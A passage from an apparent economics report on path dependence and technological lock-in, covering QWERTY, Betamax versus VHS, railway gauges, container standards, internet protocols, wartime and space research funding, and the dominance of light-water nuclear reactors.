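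If Remington had gone bankrupt in 1878, touch typing might have developed around another keyboard. That is conjecture, but it fits the pattern in Arthur's model. One bankruptcy could have changed the standard layout, which decades of later campaigning for better layouts failed to do.

### Was QWERTY a mistake?

David also claimed in 1985 that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". His evidence came from the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. Typists using it held most of the world's speed records, and in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, retraining typists reportedly paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

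Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, call the case "highly problematic". They tracked down the Navy study and found that its two groups of typists were not comparable and that the Navy had measured them differently. It compared the Dvorak group's speed on the first and last days of training, but for the QWERTY group it compared averages over the first four and last four days, which understates that group's improvement.

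Later evidence suggests a much smaller advantage. In *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, West (1998) had eight experienced typists type common pairs of letters on both keyboards, and they were 4 per cent faster on Dvorak. This is weak evidence about office work, but the size of the gain affects whether retraining is worthwhile. If retraining takes 100 hours, a typist who becomes 4 per cent faster needs about 2,500 hours of typing to recover the time, compared with about 330 hours for a gain of 30 per cent. It could therefore be sensible to keep using QWERTY even when you know that Dvorak is slightly better.

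Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, met the needs and solved the technical problems of their time very efficiently. If so, chance had less to do with the original design than David's story suggests. But this doesn't explain why a layout suited to the typebars of 1873 is still used on keyboards without typebars.

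The dispute over typing speeds reflects a more general objection. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that economists use "path dependence" for three different claims. They illustrate these claims with a story many people believed about video recorders, that Sony's Betamax was better than VHS, the format that won.

| Degree | Claim | What it would mean for video recorders |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice has lasting effects, but there was no better option | The formats were equally good and chance decided between them |
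| Second | The choice proved worse, but nobody could have known at the time | Betamax turned out to be better only after VHS had won |
| Third | The choice was worse, and people could have avoided it or could profitably reverse it now | Most buyers preferred Betamax but didn't know that others did too |

They accept that first- and second-degree path dependence are common. Only the third degree contradicts standard economics, and they think it is rare because someone could usually make money by preventing it.

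Liebowitz and Margolis use an example of Arthur's with only one kind of buyer. The first buyer gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster and is the better choice once more than thirty people have adopted it. Arthur's buyers look only at today's payoffs, so the first one chooses A and so does everyone after. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that buyers can all choose B from the start if they know how the payoffs will develop and if later adoptions benefit earlier buyers too. If B has an owner, the owner can also sell at a loss to early buyers and recover the money from later ones. If nobody knows that B will improve, choosing A is not an avoidable mistake.

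A deliberate push for an inferior technology may not last if the owner of a better one spends money to undo its effect. This argument is weaker where nobody owns the alternatives, as with keyboard layouts whose patents have expired, or where buyers can't tell which option will improve. It also assumes that people can know which option is better. Arthur, citing a 1970 NASA study, suggested that steam cars might have matched petrol cars with as much development. Liebowitz and Margolis reply to a similar claim about electric cars that nobody can know what a century of investment in them would have produced. Their objection weakens the case for calling petrol a mistake, but it doesn't show that petrol was bound to win.

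### Betamax and VHS

The real history of video recorders supports Liebowitz and Margolis better than the keyboard does. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975, with cassettes that recorded for one hour, and had a near-monopoly in the United States for almost two years. The Japanese firm JVC chose a larger cassette for its VHS format so that it could record for two hours, long enough for a film. The two machines were otherwise very similar.

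The American company RCA wanted to sell a machine that could record a whole football game. Its supplier, JVC's parent company Matsushita, produced a four-hour VHS machine within six weeks, and RCA launched it in the summer of 1977 for $1,000. Zenith, which sold Betamax machines in America, cut its price to $996, but VHS was outselling Betamax within months, and by more than two to one by mid-1979. Betamax's share of the world market had fallen to 12 per cent by 1983, and a year later every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS.

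There is also little evidence that Betamax had the better picture. The magazine *Consumer Reports* rated VHS higher in two reviews and Betamax higher in one, and found no difference in a fourth. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude that buyers wanted longer recordings and that Sony's head start was not enough to keep them with Betamax.

VHS also won in Europe and Japan, which is evidence against luck. If chance had decided the outcome, we might expect some countries to have settled on Betamax, though the markets weren't fully independent because many of the same manufacturers supplied them. The size of the victory still points to increasing returns. Each side quickly matched the other's price cuts and improvements, and by the early 1980s Betamax could record for five hours. That was enough for most people who wanted to tape a film, yet the format nearly disappeared. Recording time seems to have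 decided which format won, and the benefits of compatibility seem to explain why it won by so much.

### History without inefficiency

David (2000) replied in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* that his critics had confused whether an outcome depends on history with whether it is wasteful. He states in the abstract of another paper, *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure.

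Two of Arthur's examples show why. In one, cars arrive on an island whose drivers don't care which side of the road they use. A dog running into the road at the right moment might determine which side they use for good. Neither side is better, so the outcome depends on history but isn't wasteful. In the other, the identical buyers who look only at today's payoffs choose A regardless of the order they arrive in. That outcome is wasteful if many people adopt, but no accident of timing could have changed it.

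David also thinks that Liebowitz and Margolis made their third category almost empty by definition. If everyone would be better off switching, even after paying all the switching costs, it is hard to see why they would stay. But those costs may result from an earlier choice that could have gone differently. Before 2000, for example, organisations spent heavily on repairing software that couldn't handle the new date, though another date format might have been trivial to modify.

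Lock-in protects a choice against ordinary competition, but David accepts that an outside force can still end it. His example is microwave transmission, which in the 1950s began to undermine the regulatory system that had grown up around American telephone networks, and which contributed to the break-up of the telephone company AT&T.

Liebowitz and Margolis were right to criticise the 1985 article, which claimed on weak evidence that QWERTY was a mistake. But an intervention can change the long-run course of technology without leaving anyone with an inferior product, because the outcome only has to depend on history.

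### A threshold for lasting effects

If history only determines which of several equally good options prevails, however, changing it achieves little. Allen and Donaldson repeat the economist James Rauch's question: "Does history matter only when it matters little?" One way to approach it is with their model of where people live, which gives an explicit condition for path dependence.

In the model, each generation chooses where to live. Let C be the effect of a region's present size on its attractiveness, and H the effect of its size one generation earlier. C is often negative because crowding makes housing scarce. H is positive if earlier residents leave something useful behind, such as houses or sewers. A third number, θ, measures how strongly people respond to differences between regions. If conditions elsewhere stay the same, the share of a local change that survives each generation is

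ρ = θH / (1 − θC)

Persistence therefore rises with the benefits of present and past size. Unless those benefits are extreme, path dependence becomes possible when C + H is greater than zero, that is, when the combined benefits of size outweigh crowding. Above that threshold, some but not all geographies have more than one stable long-run pattern.

The following numbers are only illustrative. Both cases use θ = 4 and C = −0.30, so a region with 10 per cent more people is about 3 per cent less attractive. The cases differ only in how much a region benefits from its past size.

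| | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| C + H | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Local ρ per generation | 0.8/2.2 = 0.36 | 1.4/2.2 = 0.64 |
| Small lead of one of two identical regions | shrinks by 24% per generation | grows by 4% per generation |
| Final split of the population | 50:50 | 90:10 |

The last two rows come from applying the full model to two identical regions, where a migrant loses half the value of living in the new place by moving. Above the threshold, whichever region starts slightly ahead ends up with nine-tenths of the people. At first, though, its lead takes about nineteen generations to double, so several centuries of records might show almost no change.

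The local ρ is below 1 in both cases, but this doesn't show that the effect always fades. The local ρ leaves out that most children stay where they grew up, so a larger region also starts each generation with more potential residents. Allen and Donaldson warn that studies of single places can miss this.

For a technology, H would correspond to trained users and equipment still in service, and a negative C to anything that makes a popular option less attractive, such as scarce materials. The numbers can't be assumed to apply to technology, but the comparison suggests that a temporary push is more likely to have a lasting effect if its first users leave behind something that later users need.

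In *Persistence and Path Dependence in the Spatial Economy*, Allen and Donaldson (2020) estimated a richer version of the model for 4,975 parts of the United States, using data at fifty-year intervals from 1800 to 2000.

| Effect on | Present size | Size fifty years earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 0.19 (0.04) | −0.04 (0.05) |
| Quality of life | −0.26 (0.27) | 0.31 (0.18) |

The four estimates add up to about 0.2. The richer model has a more complicated threshold, but these values also allow path dependence there. Only the effect of present size on productivity is clearly different from zero, so the total is quite uncertain.

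They then simulated a hundred alternative histories. In each, they randomly swapped the underlying productivity of places with similar populations in 1900, such as the areas around Buffalo and Cincinnati, and left later conditions as they were. In the typical place, a population 10 per cent lower in 1900 led to one about 4 per cent lower in 2000. If the effect faded at a constant rate, its half-life would be about seventy years. On the best estimates, the effect had practically disappeared by 2500, and all the simulated histories eventually led to the same pattern of settlement.

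That result is fragile. When Allen and Donaldson raised the effect of past size on productivity from −0.04 to 0.045, a change within the margin of error, the histories ended in three different patterns. Near the top of the range, they ended in eight, and average welfare in the best was about twice that in the worst. Their answer to Rauch is that when history matters, it can matter a great deal. The simulations hold conditions fixed for centuries after 2000, so they are better as illustrations of how the model works than as forecasts for American cities.

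The slow fading also looks hard to reconcile with Japan, where bombed cities regained their relative size in under twenty years. At the American rate, about four-fifths of the loss would have remained by then. The two cases differ perhaps because the simulated change in productivity lasted fifty years, long enough for people to build homes elsewhere, whereas the heaviest bombing lasted five months. Allen and Donaldson also cite work by Peters on refugees whom the authorities sent to different parts of Germany after the Second World War. Where the refugees made a place's population 10 per cent larger, it was still almost 9 per cent larger fifty years later.

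## Do technical standards outlast the conditions that produced them?

Increasing returns and switching costs should make an early technical standard last unusually long. Railway gauge, the shipping container and the protocols of the internet have outlived the circumstances in which people chose them. It is much less clear how far they changed the technology built on them.

### Railway gauge

Stephenson's main rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830, planned to set the rails 5 feet 6 inches apart. Stephenson won the contract and kept the 4 feet 8 inches he knew from Newcastle, adding half an inch to give the wheels more room. Puffert thinks that if the rivals had built the line, the worldwide history of gauge would have been different, perhaps very different.

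Engineers came from abroad to study the new railway, and Puffert's *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890* (2000) describes what the Americans among them learned. Three engineers from the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad widened their planned track from 4 feet 6 inches to Stephenson's 4 feet 8½ inches so that it would take the same cars. Others concluded only that the rails should be about five feet apart. Early American lines therefore used four gauges within a range of 3½ inches, and cars from the narrower ones couldn't run on five-foot track. In Ohio, the promoters of one line reportedly liked the whistle on a locomotive built for New Jersey's gauge of 4 feet 10 inches. They bought it and laid track to fit, and most of the state's railways adopted the same gauge.

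By the mid-1860s the eastern half of the continent had nine regions, each with its own prevailing track gauge. From an average point on the network, a car could reach only 18 per cent of the total mileage without a change of gauge. In *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (2001), Puffert models the choice of gauge for each new line as a trade-off between the engineer's preference and the gauge of neighbouring lines. Chance events determined which gauges became regional standards and how far each region spread.

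Early coordination might have prevented most of this. In 1832 an unsigned commentary in the *American Rail-road Journal* predicted the trouble and suggested that laws in two or three of the main states, or an agreement among a few large railways, would probably be enough for a common gauge, but nobody acted on it. Thirty years later, imposing a gauge from above was harder. President Lincoln chose five feet for the first transcontinental railway, but midwestern railways and their eastern allies persuaded Congress to specify the 4 feet 8½ inches they already used.

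Southern railways had standardised on a five-foot gauge because one early line, running inland from Charleston, happened to grow into the region's main network. By the 1880s they exchanged so much traffic with the rest of the country that the difference in gauge had become expensive. A few lines on the edge of the region began converting in 1881, and each conversion made the next more worthwhile. In 1885 the managers of the major lines agreed to convert at the same time. On 31 May and 1 June 1886, workers converted more than 13,000 miles of track.

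The change cost an estimated $150 a mile, including the equipment, or about $2 million for those 13,000 miles. It was cheap because most of a railway's cost is in preparing the ground, which stayed as it was. Crews pulled up the spikes along one rail, pushed the rail inwards and spiked it down again. The new width was 4 feet 9 inches, the gauge of the powerful Pennsylvania Railroad and close enough to Stephenson's for the same cars to use both. By 1890 a car could reach 90 per cent of the continental network from an average starting point.

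Lock-in can therefore end quickly when the gains are large and the owners can agree. But the southern railways gave up a regional standard for the one that most of the continent already used. Puffert points out that wherever countries have resolved differences in gauge, one of the earliest gauges has become the standard. An early gauge was most likely to last if it had the larger network by the time the regions began to trade heavily with each other.

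Elsewhere, differences in track gauge remain. Australia and Argentina each have three regional gauges, and the gauge still changes at the French-Spanish border and at most external borders of the former Soviet Union. Spain has kept its own gauge because converting would cost an estimated $5 billion. Puffert suggests that traffic between regions may be too light to justify the expense, or that the railways belong to different states that can't easily share the costs and gains.

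Divided ownership helped keep Britain's small coal wagons in use despite the large gains from replacing them. The historian Scott, cited by Puffert, estimates that larger modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. But collieries owned many of the old wagons, and the law required railways either to carry them or to compensate the owners. The small wagons survived until the state took over the coal and railway industries after the Second World War.

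### The shipping container

In 1961, after years of bargaining, an American committee settled on shipping containers 8 feet wide and 8 feet high, in lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 feet. Egyedi's *The Standardized Container* traces these sizes to the limits that American law placed on lorries and railway wagons. Two American shipping companies, Sea-Land and Matson, were already using containers 35 and 24 feet long in the late 1950s. They still handled 70 per cent of American container transport in 1965, but neither length became the standard.

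The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) took up the question the same year. European railways already used a smaller container, and the Dutch delegation wanted boxes 2,500 millimetres wide rather than 2,438, because most European roads allowed it. The United States, Britain and Japan would accept the extra 62 millimetres only if no box was longer than 30 feet. The Europeans considered the 40-foot length indispensable, so they gave up the extra width. Sea-Land, which had lost the argument over length, released its patent on the corner fitting that cranes use to lift and stack the boxes. The committee unanimously accepted a modified version of the fitting in 1965.

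In the early 1980s the United States relaxed its road limits to allow longer and wider vehicles, and the chairman of the ISO committee proposed a wider container. Shipping lines objected that they would have to replace too much equipment, and the committee dropped the idea in 1985. A later proposal for a 49-foot box became a committee draft in 1991, but a worldwide review found that the gains would be marginal and that too many ships, cranes and containers already fitted the old sizes. The European Union's plan for a wider 45-foot container met the same obstacle, according to *Carrying Capacity of Containers*.

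Containers greatly reduced the cost of moving goods between land and sea. Dock workers in Britain and Europe handled 1.7 tons an hour in 1965 and 30 tons an hour with containers in 1970, according to figures from the consultancy McKinsey cited in *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015). The paper measures the effect on trade by following about 500 product groups between pairs of countries from 1962 to 1990, at intervals of about five years. It counts a pair as containerised once both countries had a container port or railway terminal. Its method removes the effects of anything that influenced all of one country's trade, or all trade in one product, during a given period.

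| Comparison | Countries | Extra trade | Did growth already differ beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containerised pairs with other pairs | 22 industrial | 1,240% after 15 years | Not in the main estimate, but in some variants |
| Containerised pairs with other pairs | 157 | 900% after 15 years | Yes |
| Goods that fit in containers with other goods, within containerised pairs | 22 industrial | 17.4% within 5 years | No |
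| Goods that fit in containers with other goods, within containerised pairs | 157 | 14% after 15 years | No |

The first two figures are too large to take at face value. Countries may have built container ports because their trade was already growing, and Bernhofen and colleagues advise caution. The lower two are more credible because they rely on a list that German engineers drew up in 1968 of the goods suitable for containers, and it is hard to think of another influence that would have favoured only those goods. These estimates may understate the total effect, since better ports and railways also helped goods unsuitable for containers.

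The result also depends on which goods are listed as suited to containers. When Bernhofen and colleagues removed goods that American shipping records from 2003 showed to be wrongly classified, the gain for industrial countries rose to 85 per cent after ten years. In that version, however, trade in goods suited to containers appears to have been growing faster before containers arrived. In the main estimate, the industrial countries' trade growth returned to normal after five years but the extra trade remained, so the effect was a level effect.

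These figures all compare having containers with not having them, so they don't measure the effect of the ISO sizes. If the committee had chosen 35-foot boxes, trade might have grown just as much. Agreeing on a common size probably mattered more than which size it was. It allowed carriers to handle each other's containers and encouraged leasing companies to buy large fleets that shippers could rent. The first transatlantic container services began in 1966, a year after the committee settled the fittings, so the agreement may have brought the shift to containers forward, though nobody knows by how many years.

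### Internet protocols

Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a standard for computer networks, failed even though many governments backed it. It was a set of protocols, or rules for exchanging data, meant to let computers of any make work together. ISO began the project in 1977. By the mid-1980s, as IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* recounts, it had the support of the large computer makers, telephone companies and governments on three continents. In 1988 the US Department of Commerce required all computers that federal agencies bought after August 1990 to use it.

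The US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded the research that produced the rival protocols, TCP/IP, and paid researchers to build them into popular operating systems. On 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the older protocol on its own network, so contractors had to switch to stay connected. Anyone could use TCP/IP for free, whereas equipment makers had to buy each paper copy of the OSI standards from ISO. OSI's committees also settled their main technical dispute by including both competing designs, which made the system larger and more complicated. The OSI project had stalled by the mid-1990s.

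The internet engineer Noel Chiappa (2013), commenting on the IEEE Spectrum article, adds that TCP/IP's head start in users was "really a Big Deal", because people gain more from joining a larger network. The American government had backed both protocols. Its OSI mandate created demand for products that were slow to appear, while ARPA's money had already produced working software and users.

Success then made TCP/IP hard to revise. IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol in general use, has only about 4.3 billion addresses. In July 1992 several leaders of the internet's standards bodies recommended considering an OSI protocol as its replacement, and hundreds of engineers revolted. IEEE Spectrum attributes this to prejudice against anything from OSI. Dave Crocker (2013), who sat on one of those bodies, disagrees, recalling that the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of being chosen and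 that people objected because the leaders had picked it before the community had finished comparing the candidates. On his account, a dispute over procedure may have changed which protocol succeeded IPv4.

Engineers defined the successor, IPv6, in 1996, but in 2013 it still carried only about 1 per cent of internet traffic. In April 2026 Google measured half of its users reaching its services over IPv6 for the first time. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026), published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, puts the worldwide share of users able to use it at 42 per cent. APNIC's figure is lower, probably because it weights each economy by its estimated number of internet users. A reader of the post observed that both measures have risen by about ten percentage points every three years since 2018. At that pace the transition would finish in the early 2040s.

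Southern railways changed their gauge in two days partly because the managers of all the major lines could meet and set a date. ARPA could set one in 1983 because it controlled the network. Nobody can set one for today's internet. An IPv6 device also can't communicate directly with an IPv4 device, so a company that moves early has to support both and gains little until others follow. The main pressure to move is that IPv4 addresses have become scarce. They sold for about $50 each in 2019, and since 2024 Amazon has charged its cloud customers half a cent an hour (about $44 a year) for each one, according to Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services, matching IPv4*. New networks have moved fastest, such as that of the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, which had no older investment to protect.

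### Adapters and gateways

The shortage of addresses would have forced a faster change if engineers hadn't found a way around it. Network address translation lets many devices share one IPv4 address, but it adds equipment and complexity. It is what Paul David and J. A. Bunn called a gateway technology. In the definition Egyedi quotes, this is a device or convention that connects separate systems so that people can use them together as parts of a larger system. The container is another example, since it connects ships, trains and lorries.

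Nineteenth-century railways used several gateways between gauges. Some laid a third rail so trains of two gauges could share a line. Others lifted cars off one set of wheels and lowered them onto another. In 1869 Canada's Grand Trunk Railway began testing wheels that could slide to fit either gauge, but they worked badly, and in 1872 the company decided to convert its track instead.

A good gateway can prolong the life of a standard by making it cheaper to keep, as address translation has done for IPv4. It can also make a standard easier to abandon. In the 1870s, the Erie Railroad in New York laid a third rail along its six-foot main line. According to Puffert, the extra rail allowed more than twenty connected companies to convert their 1,500 miles of branch lines when it suited them, and to run their old locomotives until they wore out.

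Gateways also reduce the value of an early lead. In the earlier example from Arthur's model, a network that started with five free users had a 75 per cent chance of winning. An adapter that gave everyone nine-tenths of the benefit of the rival network would cut that chance to about 53 per cent.

A standard can therefore stay unchanged while losing much of its influence. European hauliers developed the swap body, a lighter container on folding legs, to use the full width of their roads and fit their pallets. Newer swap bodies have corner fittings that ISO cranes can lift, but the ISO fitting no longer determines the width or length of the box. Similarly, the protocols that carry web pages and video work over either version of the Internet Protocol, and companies such as Cloudflare can offer a website over both even if its own servers support only one. IPv4 could remain in use for decades while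 having less and less influence on what programmers build.

### Survival and influence

A standard may last for centuries and still have little effect on which technologies people develop. Horse-drawn coal carts, steam locomotives and passenger trains travelling at 300 kilometres an hour have all used Stephenson's gauge, which suggests the gauge did not constrain them much. Puffert found that North American rolling stock designs varied more within that gauge than between it and any of the broader ones. Vehicles for different gauges often differed only in their wheel assemblies.

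In the 1830s some British locomotive builders found the track too narrow for powerful engines. By the 1850s new designs had removed much of the disadvantage. The gauge had influenced engine design, but the result was to bring engines on narrower track closer to what a broad gauge would have allowed. Most engineers today would still prefer a somewhat wider track, though they expect only small gains from it. If Stephenson's rivals had won the contract, the world's railways might have a different width but otherwise be much the same.

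Agreeing on common container sizes had more influence than the particular sizes chosen. Shipbuilders designed vessels with vertical guides for stacking the boxes, and European railways developed a 60-foot wagon to carry three short containers or two longer ones. They would presumably have built similar equipment for boxes of a slightly different size. The European swap body is the one clear consequence of the containers' narrow width.

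The internet may be a stronger case. TCP/IP uses datagrams, packets of data that each travel separately, without a connection set up in advance. IBM and the European telephone monopolies preferred virtual circuits, which imitate a telephone call. If virtual circuits had prevailed, telephone companies might have kept more control over what people could connect to the network, and different services might have developed. But this is conjecture, and the defeat of OSI, the rival to TCP/IP, doesn't settle it, because OSI allowed both designs.

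To show that a standard changed the direction of technology, researchers would need comparable places or industries that adopted different standards for accidental reasons, as Ohio and its neighbours did. They could then use patents, prototypes and research spending to compare what engineers in each later developed. The groups should have been on similar paths before the choice, which was not true of the 157 countries in the container study. Any later difference would have to be in how the machines worked, not just in their dimensions, and would have to last after gateways became available. Working designs that engineers abandoned for not fitting the standard, and that nobody took up again, would be especially strong evidence.

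When southern railways moved their rails three inches closer together, they converted their locomotives and cars cheaply and within a few months. This is rough evidence that fifty years of five-foot track had not led them to develop a distinct technology. If it had, the change should have made much of their equipment useless.

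## Have research programmes changed the direction of technology?

A research programme can make work happen sooner, move it to another place, or lead people to develop a technology they would otherwise have neglected. Only the last changes the direction of technology. The three effects can look alike in the statistics, and researchers need a different comparison to detect each one.

| Effect | Example | Evidence needed |
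|---|---|---|
| Sooner | Engineers build a device in 1943 instead of 1953 | How close other teams were |
| Elsewhere | Electronics firms gather near Boston instead of Chicago | Patents or jobs in funded and unfunded regions |
| Different | Power companies build water-cooled reactors instead of gas-cooled ones | What people built where the programme had no influence |

### The wartime research office

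Before 1940 the US federal government funded little research outside agriculture. In June of that year the engineer Vannevar Bush and other leading scientists persuaded President Roosevelt to pay universities and companies for military research. A year later the effort became the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which lasted only for the war. Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, count more than 2,200 OSRD contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the height of the war, nearly one in eight American patents came from government-funded research.

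Gross and Sampat divide American invention into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county. For each cluster they calculate the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD funding. In communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT's Radiation Laboratory developed radar, the share was 45.5 per cent. They then compare yearly patenting from 1930 to 1970 in clusters with higher and lower shares.

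Before 1940 these clusters grew at similar rates. Patenting in the heavily funded ones jumped during the war, fell back when it ended, and then grew faster than in the others. By 1970 they were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters without OSRD funding. In Middlesex, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, returned to their pre-war level, and by 1965 were more than ten times that level. The gap between funded and unfunded clusters was still widening when the data end, so its half-life can't be estimated.

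OSRD's managers chose projects for their use in the war and gave little thought to later sales, so they are unlikely to have simply picked fields that were about to flourish. They put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, for example, because they expected rockets to matter only in future wars. Their choice of places was less accidental, and the whole effect comes from counties that were already in the top 5 per cent for patents in the 1930s. The same money might therefore have achieved little in places with few inventors.

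Most of the later growth came from firms that had not been OSRD contractors, and from patents that did not cite OSRD-funded ones. The effect was similar in clusters with much and with little government-funded invention after the war, so postwar government funding doesn't explain it well. Firms moved in from other counties and fields, new firms started, and inventors cited their neighbours' patents more often. The effect was about twice as large in places with a leading university. This pattern looks like increasing returns, with inventors attracting other inventors, much as leading scientists did at the German universities Waldinger studied.

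But firms that move into a funded cluster take their patenting away from somewhere else. Suppose a funded cluster files 150 patents a year and an unfunded one files 100. The programme added 50 patents if each cluster would otherwise have filed 100, but if each would have filed 125, it added none and only moved 25 from one to the other. The gap is 50 per cent in both cases. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that their comparison measures how much the gap widened, not the effect on each cluster. They also find that patenting fell after the war in the most lightly funded clusters, which suggests that some of the work moved.

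Gross and Sampat therefore also compare countries. After the war, patenting in the most heavily funded classes of technology grew over 50 per cent more at the American patent office than at those of Britain and France. At the American office, patents by American inventors in these classes grew nearly 80 per cent more than patents by foreigners. They conclude that the programme permanently turned American invention towards electronics and communications.

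The evidence that American technology changed direction is fairly convincing, but 25 years of post-war data is a short period for calling the change permanent. The cause is less certain. Cold War demand for radar and missiles may have pushed American firms the same way, and the tests within the United States can't rule that out as a reason for the gap between countries. The evidence also only compares places, so if American firms did work that British firms would otherwise have done, the direction of technology worldwide did not change.

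The programme mostly sped up the world's development of radar, since several countries had already developed early versions independently in the 1930s. In a 1946 history quoted by Gross and Sampat, MIT claimed that five years of work had advanced the field by 25 years. Taken literally, this means that the field would have taken about twenty years longer to reach the same point without the programme. But MIT was judging its own laboratory, so the figure is probably too high.

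### The space race

NASA spent even more. Its budget peaked in 1966 at about $51 billion in 2021 prices, or 4.4 per cent of all federal spending. But it hired firms that already had the right skills, and those firms might have grown without it. To get round this problem, Kantor and Whalley (2023), in *Moonshot*, used the CIA's declassified estimates of Soviet space technology as a list of what space flight required, then searched American patents from before 1958 for similar technical terms. They could then identify which industries in which counties were well placed to win space contracts, without relying on NASA's own choices.

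The study covered manufacturing in 86 urban counties from 1947 to 1992. In the American Economic Association's podcast interview *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor says that the favoured industries grew by about 35 to 50 per cent relative to others. Other industries in the same counties did not benefit, and neither did neighbouring counties. The favoured firms hired more people and produced more, but they did not become noticeably more productive, and the effects were not much larger by the early 1990s.

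Each dollar of NASA spending added about 30 cents to local output, compared with the 60 to 80 cents that Florida State University (2026) gives as typical for government spending. The 30-cent figure should be treated with caution, because Kantor and Whalley's 2023 draft put it at $1.60. The published *Moonshot* (2025) describes the economic effects as modest. But the draft and the later interview both report little sign that new knowledge made nearby firms more productive.

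Comparing counties can't reveal the effect of knowledge that spread evenly across the country and raised productivity everywhere at once. The study also leaves out universities, NASA's own research centres and everything outside manufacturing. According to *Space exploration and economic growth*, a commentary on a different study, space activity in the 1960s and 1970s raised American GDP by an average of 2.2 per cent after twenty years. Both results could be right. A gain of that kind would be a level effect and wouldn't show whether engineers had developed different technologies.

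Kantor thinks the moon programme mostly combined existing ideas and "just sped up the development of those ideas." If so, the programme led to work being done sooner. This is a historical judgement and not a finding of the study, which measures output rather than the dates of inventions.

Who received the money may help explain the contrast with OSRD. Much of the wartime research took place in new university laboratories, in fields with few established firms. In 1965, ten companies received nearly 70 per cent of NASA's spending on its main contractors, and universities accounted for only 1.7 per cent of the programme's workforce. But part of the contrast may come from the different measures used, since one study counts patents and the other measures manufacturing.

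### The Navy's reactor

Civilian nuclear power offers better evidence of a change in direction, because the competing reactors were physically different. Every power reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat, and most need a moderator to slow the neutrons that sustain the reaction. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both, but the water absorbs some of the neutrons, so the fuel has to be enriched uranium. Reactors with graphite or heavy water as the moderator can run on natural uranium, which requires no enrichment plant.

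In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, but light water reactors came to dominate instead. The economist Robin Cowan argued in *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990) that this was mainly because the US Navy had developed light water heavily before any civilian market existed.

Hyman Rickover, the officer in charge of the Navy's programme, needed a reactor that would fit in a submarine. He backed two designs, one cooled by pressurised water and one by liquid sodium. The water-cooled *Nautilus* went to sea in January 1955. The sodium-cooled *Seawolf* followed two years later, but its steam system leaked, and the Navy soon replaced the reactor with a water-cooled one.

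Meanwhile the American government wanted a civilian nuclear power station before the Soviet Union could claim the lead. *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design*, in Physics Today, explains that the fastest way was to adapt a reactor Rickover's team had designed for an aircraft carrier. The resulting plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, was running by the end of 1957. Milton Shaw, who had led the work, became head of the government's civilian reactor development in 1964.

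From 1963, General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen light-water plants at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. This was roughly the strategy that Liebowitz and Margolis expect from the owner of a good technology, though the Navy had already paid for much of the development. Power companies took the low prices as a sign that the technology was ready and ordered dozens more. American loans and supplies of enriched uranium helped win customers in Europe.

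Britain and France spent fifteen years trying to make gas-cooled graphite reactors the world's standard. France sold its last one, to Spain, in 1967. By the end of 1975, only Canada's heavy-water design survived as a possible competitor to light-water reactors, according to a history by Bupp and Derian quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*.

Cowan's explanation is that a reactor type improves as people build and run it. Designers, welders, operators and safety inspectors all learned about light-water reactors, and much of what they learned did not apply to gas-cooled or sodium-cooled ones. Each new plant also gave the next buyer a better idea of what to expect. This resembles Arthur's model, with the Navy's reactors as the first few adoptions.

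The cost of building nuclear plants in the United States rose steeply in the 1970s, when learning should have lowered it. Stricter safety rules were part of the reason. Operators did learn to keep their plants running for more of the year, and a power company may reasonably prefer a design whose faults it already knows. Experience could therefore have favoured light-water reactors over other designs even as they became more expensive, but the argument would be stronger if costs had fallen.

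### Would light water have won anyway?

Cowan wrote that engineers considered light water inferior to other designs. Gas-cooled reactors can run hotter and turn more of their heat into electricity, and Canada's reactors can refuel without shutting down. But the alternatives also had serious problems. Britain began building an advanced gas-cooled reactor at Dungeness in the mid-1960s, but it didn't produce power until 1983. Fort St Vrain, a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in Colorado, broke down so often that its owner closed it in 1989, after about ten years of commercial service.

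These failures make it hard to call the choice of light water a mistake. They don't prove it was the better technology, because engineers never had as many plants of the rival designs on which to fix their flaws. But as in the case of QWERTY, the intervention, here the Navy's, could have changed the outcome even if the winning design was no worse than the others.

Other countries' choices help show whether the US Navy's work on light-water reactors changed the direction of nuclear power. If many countries had arrived at light water independently, the Navy would look less important. Most did not, including France, Germany, Japan and Britain. French, German and Japanese manufacturers built light-water reactors under American licences, and France gave up its own design in 1969, when the American one already had many orders. Britain didn't open its first light-water power station until 1995.

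The Soviet Union is the important exception, because its engineers developed their own pressurised-water reactors and had a civilian one producing electricity by 1964. But the country also had a submarine programme, so this may show only that two navies that needed a compact reactor made the same choice. The Soviet Union also built large graphite reactors for electricity, which suggests that light water was not the only sensible design on land.

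Light water also had an advantage in the United States because the government had already built enormous enrichment plants for its nuclear weapons, which made enriched fuel easier to get there than in Britain, France or Canada. General Electric's version, in which the water boils inside the reactor, grew out of experiments at a government laboratory rather than a submarine reactor.

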